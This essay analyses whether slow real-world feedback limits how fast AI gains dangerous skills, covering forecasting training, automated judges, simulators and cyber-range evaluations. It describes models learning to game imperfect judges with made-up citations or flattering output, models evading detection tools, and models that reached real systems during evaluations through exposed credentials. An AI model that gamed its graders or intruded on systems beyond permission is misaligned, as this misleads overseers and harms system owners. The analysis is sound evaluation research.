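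Money can buy some of the missing data. AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way" past shortages. Reed doesn't think money would remove the delay. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, wore a camera and described the job aloud, Reed expects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt to train on them would fail, and that working out how to use this new kind of data would take longer still.

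The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, since both accept that some experiments can't be hurried. In Transformer's example, an AI system might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. The two sides disagree about how long everything else takes. One expects world-changing effects to start within months of AI systems taking over AI research. The other expects this to take perhaps five years, or 20, or more, which would leave much more time to prepare defences against a particular dangerous skill.

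### Choices nobody has made yet

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a simulator could supply the practice that records can't. The first is that a sealed-off system would have trouble telling real improvement from better test scores. He cites a finding about SWE-Bench, a well-known test of software repair, which is supposed to be easy to grade. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

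Reed's other reason, which he admits is more speculative, concerns preferences. It comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could calculate what an economy should produce, because the necessary information emerges only as millions of people buy and sell. Reed argues that a data centre likewise can't simulate whether a product, a restaurant or a political slogan is any good, because that depends on how people respond to it, and there is no response to record until they encounter it.

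He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game of diplomacy and war that takes about 12 hours. Reed plays rarely and spends weeks beforehand planning his moves. The plans are useless within about five minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

The story may support a different conclusion. Reed says he seldom plays. Someone who had played 500 games would presumably do much better at a table of strangers, even without knowing their preferences, because people resemble one another and their past choices are a good guide to future ones. An experienced restaurateur can't be sure that a new restaurant will succeed but still guesses better than a beginner. So the argument from preferences seems to imply a limit on how accurate a simulated public could be, but that limit might be high or low.

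The argument also doesn't apply when no one's choice affects the outcome. Whether a cell line survives a procedure is determined before anyone checks. A developer may have to wait two weeks for the result, but in principle a good enough model of the cell could predict it. Reed's point about preferences therefore applies more directly to persuasion than to the other three families of dangerous skill.

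Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed skill, because success means doing better than rivals, who may be using the same AI. Cotra agrees that AI would raise the standard for everyone, but adds that people without AI advice would then be unable to compete. An attacker faces a similar problem if the defenders have equally good tools, because no amount of practice then guarantees success.

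### Self-driving cars and people who don't wait

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of learning in the real world is the self-driving car. Its development followed a loop in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and the data led to better technology. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much the driving could expand with each round.

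The wait for self-driving cars did end. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes them as safer than human drivers. This case supports the claim that the world can slow learning a great deal, but it gives no reason to think that a skill will stay out of reach.

Some of those two decades went on proving the cars safe, which is a different job from teaching them to drive. If a system makes *n* independent attempts without a single failure, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is below about

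3 ÷ *n*.

To show that a self-driving car has a serious failure less than once in a million trips, a company needs about three million trips without one, even if the car has driven perfectly since the first day. If engineers change the software substantially, at least part of the count has to start again.

Criminals don't have to show that their tools are reliable. If a harmful tool works only one time in ten, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. No regulator would license a car that unreliable, but the tool might be good enough for an attacker whose failed attempts do them little harm and are hard to trace.

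Cotra makes a version of this point in her conversation with Narayanan. When Narayanan says that AI will change society slowly, he is thinking of how long it takes to reach the last hospital or law firm, while she is asking where the first explosive consequence will happen. Harmful users don't need regulatory approval and have no cautious customers, so the things that slow helpful uses of AI won't slow them.

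Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the car industry shows how much those restraints matter. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Careful firms won partly because regulators and the public punished careless ones, but an organised criminal group has no licence that regulators could revoke. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics need separate study. Armed forces are among the users who might accept high risks to learn quickly.

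Still, Cotra's point applies more to using a skill than to acquiring one. Criminals rarely train leading models. They use models built by companies, which do have to consider regulators, customers and their reputations. A harmful user who wanted to teach a model something new would also have to wait as long as everyone else for cells or electorates to respond, usually with fewer laboratories and less money.

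### Looking for transfer in current results

Narayanan told Cotra that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against the speed-limit argument. He said the most persuasive experiment would be to develop, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world ability such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

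One test of such generalisation is the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each on average. An AI agent attempts a whole project, and judges decide whether the result would meet the standard a client expects from a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

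When Mazeika, Ren and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, which would be six of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which would be about 99 projects.

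That is a very large change in 13 months, and it happened on work that a program can't easily mark. For example, no automated test can tell you whether a client would accept an architectural drawing. The result counts against reading the speed-limit argument to mean that such work would improve only gradually, over decades.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress differently. Its "time horizon" expresses what a model can do as a length of human work, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on many tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve they fit has roughly this form:

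chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls away. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours, so a long horizon doesn't imply that the model is reliable over that length.

Horizons have grown faster than most people forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. She revised that less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, more than double the previous model's figure. She warned that the estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few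 long tasks and researchers had guessed how long people would need for many of them.

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. It also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower starting point. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

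Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It cautions that those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

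The chasm is compatible with a good deal of transfer. If a model's checkable skills double while its open-ended skills rise by a third, both improve even though the gap between them grows. A verdict of "rejected" or "not useful" can also hide improvement, since a paper that narrowly misses the standard gets the same mark as a hopeless one. Gradual improvement could therefore look sudden. An agent whose freelance work had been getting steadily better would score close to zero on the Remote Labor Index until its work reached the professional standard, and its score might then climb quickly.

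### Why a rising score doesn't reveal its cause

The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% may show that practice on code carries over to everything else, but a developer could also have produced it by training directly on projects like those in the index. Companies have good reason to do this, because freelance work is worth money. If they did, the jump would show that developers had found ways to practise architecture and animation, but it would be very weak evidence about skills they hadn't practised.

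The Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5 with a stronger harness (the tools around the model) than earlier models had used, so part of the gain between those results may also have come from better tools rather than from what the model had learned.

Real-world use could also have contributed to the improvement, which would be evidence for Reed's view. Toner pointed out in 2025 that once agents were widely used, a developer could ask users to mark each job as a success or a failure and train the next model on their answers. If the improvement came from millions of these ratings, the models got better at real work by doing it, as Reed predicted.

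Outsiders have struggled for some time to tell whether a model's new skill spread from other training or was trained directly. Toner gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. It looked like a case of reasoning skill spreading beyond mathematics and code, but OpenAI said it had trained the system on new browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner couldn't tell whether that training was extensive, or whether a little was enough because the underlying model had already learned so much from code. Narayanan had the same difficulty with a much smaller test. He plays rock-paper-scissors with new models and always wins because he lets them go first. When asked why he won, one model answered that he could read robot minds. A later version handled the situation much better. Narayanan assumed that OpenAI had trained it to understand its circumstances,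 but he had no way to check.

A developer could test cleanly for transfer by training two copies of a model identically, except that one never saw environments involving, say, architecture, and then giving both the same architectural projects. If the copy without that practice did almost as well, transfer would be the likely explanation. Cotra says that outsiders can't build good tests like this because they don't know what companies train on. She and Narayanan discuss one attempt to avoid this problem, in which researchers gave a model a phrasebook for a language it had never encountered. The model learned something, but Cotra found the result unsatisfying because the test stopped well short of fluency. For now, the companies that could run a proper comparison have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. Cotra worries that they could develop very general abilities through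 internal use alone, with few early signs visible outside.

This evidence also leaves out tasks whose results are slow to arrive, and for dangerous capabilities that may be its most important gap. Slow tasks aren't necessarily hard to score. Toner gives the example of a proposed chemical reaction, which either produces the substance or doesn't, but someone has to go to a laboratory to find out. Scoring work in the Remote Labor Index takes taste and judgment, but a person can look at a finished animation and reach a verdict the same day. The same goes for METR's evaluation designs and the research papers that reviewers turned down. These tests show how well models do when an expert has to judge the work. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model can learn to make choices whose consequences take months to appear, such as which line of research to pursue, because none of them runs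 long enough to find out.

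## Records, automated judges and simulators as substitutes for real outcomes

A developer who can't wait months for an outcome can train a model on a substitute. Old records may show how similar cases turned out, another AI system can grade each attempt, or a simulator can predict the attempt's result.

### Training on events that have already happened

Forecasting is the best-developed example of practice on old records. A question such as whether a government will fall by the summer can take months to resolve, so a model that waited for each answer would get only a few rounds of feedback a year. But a language model knows nothing about events after its developer collected its training text, so the developer can ask it to predict an election held after that date and check the prediction against the known result. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model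 on such outcomes and improved its forecasting score by 27%.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, made their practice questions out of newspapers:

1. One language model read about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and wrote up to three questions about each. A sample question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.
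2. Another model threw out any question that the article didn't clearly answer, which was about 60% of them, and kept the best remaining question from each article.
3. The same model rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. A plain text search then removed questions that still contained it.
4. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained.
5. In training, the forecasting model received a question with up to five excerpts from earlier news. It gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right.
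6. A grading model compared this answer with the recorded one, and reinforcement learning proceeded as it does for code.

The hardest part is keeping the answer hidden from the model. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, even though the instructions forbade it. Search engines also leak answers, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and showed the model nothing from the last month before a question resolved. When they trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaks, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints that real questions don't contain. Training helped after they removed the leaks, and a fully filtered set of 10,000 questions worked better still.

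Some leaks are harder to see. If a developer in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, a question about whether a company will launch a product before the end of 2027 must have the answer yes, because a no can't be confirmed until the deadline passes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes this problem and two precautions. Every test question dates from after the last training question resolved, and a language model flags questions whose accompanying news contains information nobody should have had at the time.

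More recent systems search for information themselves. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a searchable news archive that ended on the date of the forecast. They trained it on 1,028 events that happened after the model's release, taken from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. The model forecast most events on several dates, so the 1,028 outcomes produced 3,965 graded attempts.

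The *AlphaBet* experiments measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers scored 0.771 on the test questions. The untrained model scored 0.731. Training reduced the score to 0.668 with one forecast date per event and to 0.626 with several. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. A developer with few real outcomes can therefore improve a model's forecasts by training it on several forecast dates for each outcome.

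Ye and colleagues also had to remove the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores from the usual training formula. When the attempts are probabilities, the standard deviation depends partly on which outcome occurs, so dividing by it gives some outcomes too much weight. In these experiments, the division made the model overconfident, though its choice of the most likely outcome stayed about as accurate as before. A method that works well for code may therefore need adjusting for noisier outcomes.

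### How good the forecasters have become

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The forecasting website's cup is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. As late as 20 August, people held second and third place behind a bot, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

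Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

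Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 and the typical "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding forecasting record, scores 68.9. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes only that parity is likely.

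*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when a person would sensibly ignore the news. It also objects that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. The company has an interest in the matter, but its second objection is a good one.

These contests don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on old events, because the underlying models were also getting better. The *AlphaBet* experiments isolate the effect of that practice by comparing one model before and after training. The trained model scored 0.626, almost the same as the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without the special training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 2,100 resolved questions and got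 an error of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Those errors are effectively equal on a test of 265 questions, but the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

Both routes work. AI systems caught up with professional forecasters on short-term questions in little more than a year of contests, even though forecasting has slow and noisy feedback. The delay alone would have suggested that mastering forecasting would take many years, but progress was faster because newspapers had already recorded the outcomes of past events.

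### What old records can't score

The archive method can only train a model to predict a limited time ahead. A fair practice question has to start after the model's knowledge ends and resolve before today, so for a model whose knowledge ended seven months ago, no question can cover more than seven months. A developer could get longer questions by training a model only on text from before 2015, for example, but would have to leave out everything written since. Any fixed set of questions also loses value, as Chandak and colleagues point out, because each new model knows about more recent events.

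A bigger problem for most dangerous skills is that developers can use records to score a model's predictions, but often not its actions. A developer can learn from a newspaper whether a candidate won, but not whether the candidate would have won with a different slogan, because nobody ran that campaign. Training a model to choose slogans requires information about the effects of slogans that weren't used.

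In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, but the experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. Causal questions are even harder. For example, if a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, the opposition's victory will predict a bad economy without having caused it.

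The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. Decisions in a real country can't be replayed this way, so the experiment may show how well models reason about causes without supplying the real outcomes they would need to practise on.

### Judges and written criteria

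Many tasks have no recorded answer at all. For these, developers can use an automated judge, a language model that marks attempts against written criteria. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. Experts write a list of criteria for a task and give each one a weight. For a business plan, one criterion might be that the plan estimates its costs.
2. The model in training makes several attempts.
3. The judge reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets.
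4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria, and the training algorithm favours the attempts with the highest totals.

An automated judge can grade a business plan in seconds, but the grade doesn't measure how the business performs. The judge can check whether the plan includes what experts consider important. If the experts are wrong about what makes a business succeed, a model trained on these grades learns their mistake.

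Automated judging is much easier when the judge has the true answer. The grading model in the newspaper experiment only had to recognise, for example, that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person, and Chandak and colleagues found by manual checking that such grading was at least 95% accurate. A model judging a plan that nobody has carried out has no true answer to compare it with.

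Training also tends to amplify a judge's mistakes. A judge might pass half of all honest attempts but every attempt that cites an impressive-sounding source, real or not. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a made-up citation at first, and the developer retrains the model after each round to reproduce the mix of attempts that passed, the odds of a made-up citation double every round. After ten rounds, about half of all attempts contain one. A developer who tested the judge on ordinary attempts at the start would have found little wrong, because it was right about nearly all of them.

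Extra computing power makes this happen sooner, because more attempts give the system more chances to find the trick. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that imperfect scoring limits how far a system can improve. The paper is theoretical, and the limit for any particular judge has yet to be measured.

A model can also exploit a score that contains no errors. The newspaper experiment compared three scoring rules, one of which used only a version of the Brier score:

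score = 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong

where *q* is the probability the model gives its own answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average score is 2*pq* − *q*². That is highest when *q* = *p*, so honesty pays, and an honest model then averages *p*².

On hard questions, the Brier rule gives a guess with a 10% chance of being right an average reward of only 0.01, so the model gains almost nothing by looking for one. Under this rule it answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. Rewarding only right answers made the model's stated probabilities so poor that it would have scored higher by always giving zero. When Chandak and colleagues added a point for each right answer to the Brier rule, the average reward for a 10% guess rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

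The researchers could repair this because the rule was a short formula and the bad behavior was easy to spot. An automated judge is harder to repair because its scoring depends on billions of parameters, and a subtly flattering business plan looks much like a good one. Developers can have people check the highest-scoring attempts or occasionally use a different judge, but human checks are slow, and two judges trained on similar text may miss the same flaws.

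### Simulators, hand-built and learned

A simulator differs from a judge in that it predicts what an attempt would lead to. Engineers build some simulators by hand, writing down the known equations and measuring the constants. This works well when people understand the process. When they don't, developers can train a neural network to imitate the process from recordings, which gives a learned simulator, or world model. In its simplest form,

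predicted next state = *f*(current state, action)

where *f* is the network. Training with one goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer records many real examples of a situation, an action and what happened next.
2. The network learns to predict what happened next.
3. An agent practises inside the network, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the agent's next action.
4. The developer tries the agent in the real world, adds the new recordings and repeats the process.

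*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey by research groups in China and Singapore, points out that besides reducing the resources needed for practice, such a network can warn an agent before it makes a mistake. The survey covers models that predict what a computer command or a web page would return, as well as models of physical scenes.

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from China's Academy of Military Sciences, compares the world models in 200 papers with traditional simulators. It finds that world models can already replace a traditional simulator in some settings that require responding to a user's actions, but that they still have trouble obeying physical laws and staying consistent over long runs. Objects appear or vanish for no reason, things pass through one another, and the same action can have different effects at different times. Wang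 and colleagues attribute these faults to the way a world model learns which images usually follow which, since it can do this without learning the laws that produce those sequences.

Agents are also harder to score in most world models than in a traditional simulator. Of the 163 papers that built a world model, only six built one from which a program could read the exact state of an object or a physical quantity during the simulation. A traditional simulator can report that a cup is two centimetres from the edge of the table. Most world models would only show a picture of the cup, so a person or an automated judge would have to decide from the picture whether the agent had succeeded. An automated judge's errors would add to the simulator's own.

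Small errors also build up. Ding and Wang calculate that if each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, independently of the others, then a task of *k* steps succeeds with probability at most δ^*k*. They were writing about online purchasing, but the same arithmetic applies to a simulator. If a simulator gets each step right 90% of the time and any error makes the later steps wrong, it gets all six steps of a six-step task right 53% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it gets all of a hundred steps right only 37% of the time. This is a serious problem for slow skills, which are usually simulated to predict far ahead.

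The difference between an agent's performance in a simulator and its performance in the real world is often called the sim-to-real gap. Learning can widen this gap, because an action that works only through a fault in the simulator scores as well as one that would work in reality. Engineers sometimes vary the simulator's settings at random, changing the friction or the weight of objects, so that the agent can't rely on any one version being exact. That helps if reality lies within the range they try, but it can't add something important that the simulator leaves out. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong substitute can be worse than none.

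Most of this research deals with video, driving and robots. It provides little evidence about simulated voters or predictive models of cells, where the underlying process is less well understood.

### A simulator that rests on a thousand tests

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of relying on simulation when the stakes are very high. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. For decades afterwards, its laboratories judged whether ageing weapons would still work by using supercomputer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

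The simulations still depended on real outcomes. The country had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests by then, and scientists could check their programs against the measurements. They were also mostly asking about designs the country had already tested, and how those designs changed with age. A government with the same computers and no test records could run similar calculations, but would have much less reason to believe them.

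The example suggests that simulators can only partly replace slow real-world feedback in developing dangerous AI capabilities. A good simulator can preserve what was learned from slow, expensive tests long after the tests have stopped, and a thief who copied it might get much of that value without running any tests. But somebody had to run the tests first, and confidence in the simulator falls as the question moves away from what they tested.

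### When a substitute is good enough

A substitute for real outcomes needs many records of past ones, though the number depends on the task. About 1,000 events were enough to improve the *AlphaBet* model substantially, because its earlier training had already covered a lot about politics and business. The type of events recorded matters as much as the number. Newspapers report election results, but rarely failed laboratory procedures or unnoticed deceptions.

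Records are also useful only if the process they describe stays much the same. Nuclear physics doesn't change, so a measurement from 1970 is as useful as ever. Past records are a much poorer guide to AI progress. Alexander notes that the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, during the year, and AI did solve one. An opponent who studies the attacker's methods and changes tactics also makes past records less useful, and does so deliberately.

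Even a good substitute needs occasional checks against reality, but it can greatly reduce their number. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average result of some procedure and has a simulator that costs almost nothing to run. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, then a standard statistical method gives

real trials needed = (1 − ρ²) × real trials needed without the simulator.

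If simulated results have a correlation of 0.9 with real outcomes, the researcher needs 19% as many real trials as without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 75%, so a mediocre simulator saves few trials. Researchers can measure this correlation only with real trials, and it can fall during training as the learner moves towards attempts that exploit the simulator's faults. Those trials therefore have to include the learner's latest attempts.

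Each of these checks takes as long as the outcome it measures. If a developer pauses training ten times to run a two-week cell culture, the checks add 20 weeks. If the outcome takes three months, ten checks add two and a half years.

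## Cyber operations, where most practice can be automated

The most faithful way to simulate a software target is to run another copy of the software. Someone who wants to practise attacking a popular web server can download the program the target runs, reset it after each attack, and run many copies at once, as developers do with coding tasks. Because the copy is the same program, practice on it carries over to the real target much better than practice on a simulated robot or a simulated voter carries over to a real one.

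Success is also easy to recognise. When an input crashes a program, a monitoring tool can record it at once. In exercises where the aim is to break into a machine, the organisers usually hide a secret string of characters on it, and anyone who produces the string has almost certainly got in. By Wei's five properties, such tasks are about as easy to practise as software repair.

But attackers can copy only what they can get hold of. An outsider can download web server software but can't copy a bank's network, with its settings, its staff and the people who watch for intruders. The more an operation depends on those things, the slower and less realistic the practice becomes. The waits in this table are approximate.

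| Stage | What shows success | Wait for a result | What a practice copy leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | A crash | Seconds per input | Very little |
| Showing that an attacker could use it | A captured secret | Minutes to hours | The target's own settings |
| Crossing a practice network | Control of a chosen machine | Hours to days | Real users and the clutter of an old network |
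| Staying undetected among live defenders | No reaction from them | Weeks or months | How people notice, reason and respond |
| Affecting industrial equipment | A physical change | Hours in simulation | The plant itself |

### Finding flaws and proving them

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, showed in 2016 that machines could find and fix software flaws without human help. At its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, seven automated systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own. The software ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had built for the contest, so the machines did not have to handle most of the complexity of ordinary programs. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against teams of human experts and came last.

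DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ended in August 2025 and used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm whose system came second, explains that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and repairing it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted, and the rules forbade human help.

At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, according to DARPA (2024). In the final, they found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these results as 77% and 61%. DARPA has also published figures of 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 flaws rather than 70.

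The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and repaired 11 of them. This is stronger evidence of skill than finding planted flaws, which may be easier to spot. DARPA says that a repair took 45 minutes on average and that each successful task cost about $152. The final took 1.9 million language-model queries, and the teams spent about $359,000 on computing altogether.

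A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but many flaws give an attacker no control over the machine. To show that a flaw is exploitable, a model has to complete the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

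AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% chance of success. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. After that, the task suite could no longer measure how good the best models were.

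AISI's short tasks are self-contained exercises, while the FrontierCyber test from the security company Irregular uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on this test. The share of challenges solved rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels aren't a very good guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI systems.

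OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026, the first of its models to reach it.

### Crossing a practice network

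Real attacks often chain dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts weeks. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise a whole attack. AISI has published results for three of these ranges.

| Practice network | Design | Complete solutions | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network, 32 steps, with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | None |
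| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol none | Automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responding |

In the two older networks, the designers had laid out a route for the model to discover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody had deliberately put a way into Zero Energy. The models received only a goal, and they reached it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI could grade the attempt without knowing the solution in advance, because recovering one particular secret counted as success, whatever the route. A developer can therefore create practice problems that none of its staff could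 solve.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Practice on whole networks is much slower than practice on single programs, but a developer with enough money can still do a great deal of it. At 15.4 hours per attempt, about 570 successive rounds fit in a year, compared with 26 for a two-week cell culture. Running a thousand attempts in parallel would cost about $168,000 per round, which a large AI company can afford. The developer could also score each attempt by how many steps it completes, so that the model learns something from runs that stop halfway.

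The models' 12 successes in 12 attempts don't measure how often they would succeed against real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the simulated company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. The designers had turned off one set of built-in Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models skip a stage AISI had meant them to complete. Even on this one network, 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

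The models could be more dangerous in other circumstances than the test suggests. AISI says that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and judged that performance would probably keep improving with more.

This directly shows that more computing power helps, which is one half of the ten-times test. Nobody has tested the other half by training a model on ten times as many records of real intrusions. Still, on problems that a computer can set and mark, models went from failing every expert task to solving a well-protected network in about 20 months. Finding flaws, exploiting them and crossing a network that nobody is watching all seem to be limited by computing power.

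### When someone is watching

On a real network, a security team may cut off an intruder within minutes of an alarm. In July 2026 AISI noted that its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts. On such a range, an attack that sets off alerts scores as well as one that doesn't, so practising there would not teach a model to avoid detection.

Developers can fix part of this by running detection products, which are also software, in a practice network and deducting points for every alert. Irregular already includes evasion among its short tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks in that set at least once. A developer could also have a second AI system defend the network, which would let attacker and defender improve against each other, as AlphaZero improved at chess by playing itself. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests.

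Human defenders are harder to simulate. If a security team doesn't react, it may have noticed nothing, or it may be watching quietly to learn what the intruder wants. The intruder may not find out which for weeks, if ever. Failures also set the intruder back, and defenders adapt to them. Staying hidden from a skilled human team is therefore the part of intrusion most likely to be held back by slow feedback, though none of the tests above measures it. How much this matters depends on how closely AI defenders resemble human ones and how many targets have a skilled team.

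Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

Attacks on industrial equipment also involve a physical process. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower show that a model can work its way through a simulated control system, but not that it could predict what a particular plant would do next. Tanks take time to fill and metal takes time to heat, and two plants with the same control software may have different pumps, wear and staff. An attacker can buy the controllers and copy the software, but can't reset a real power station after a failed attempt.

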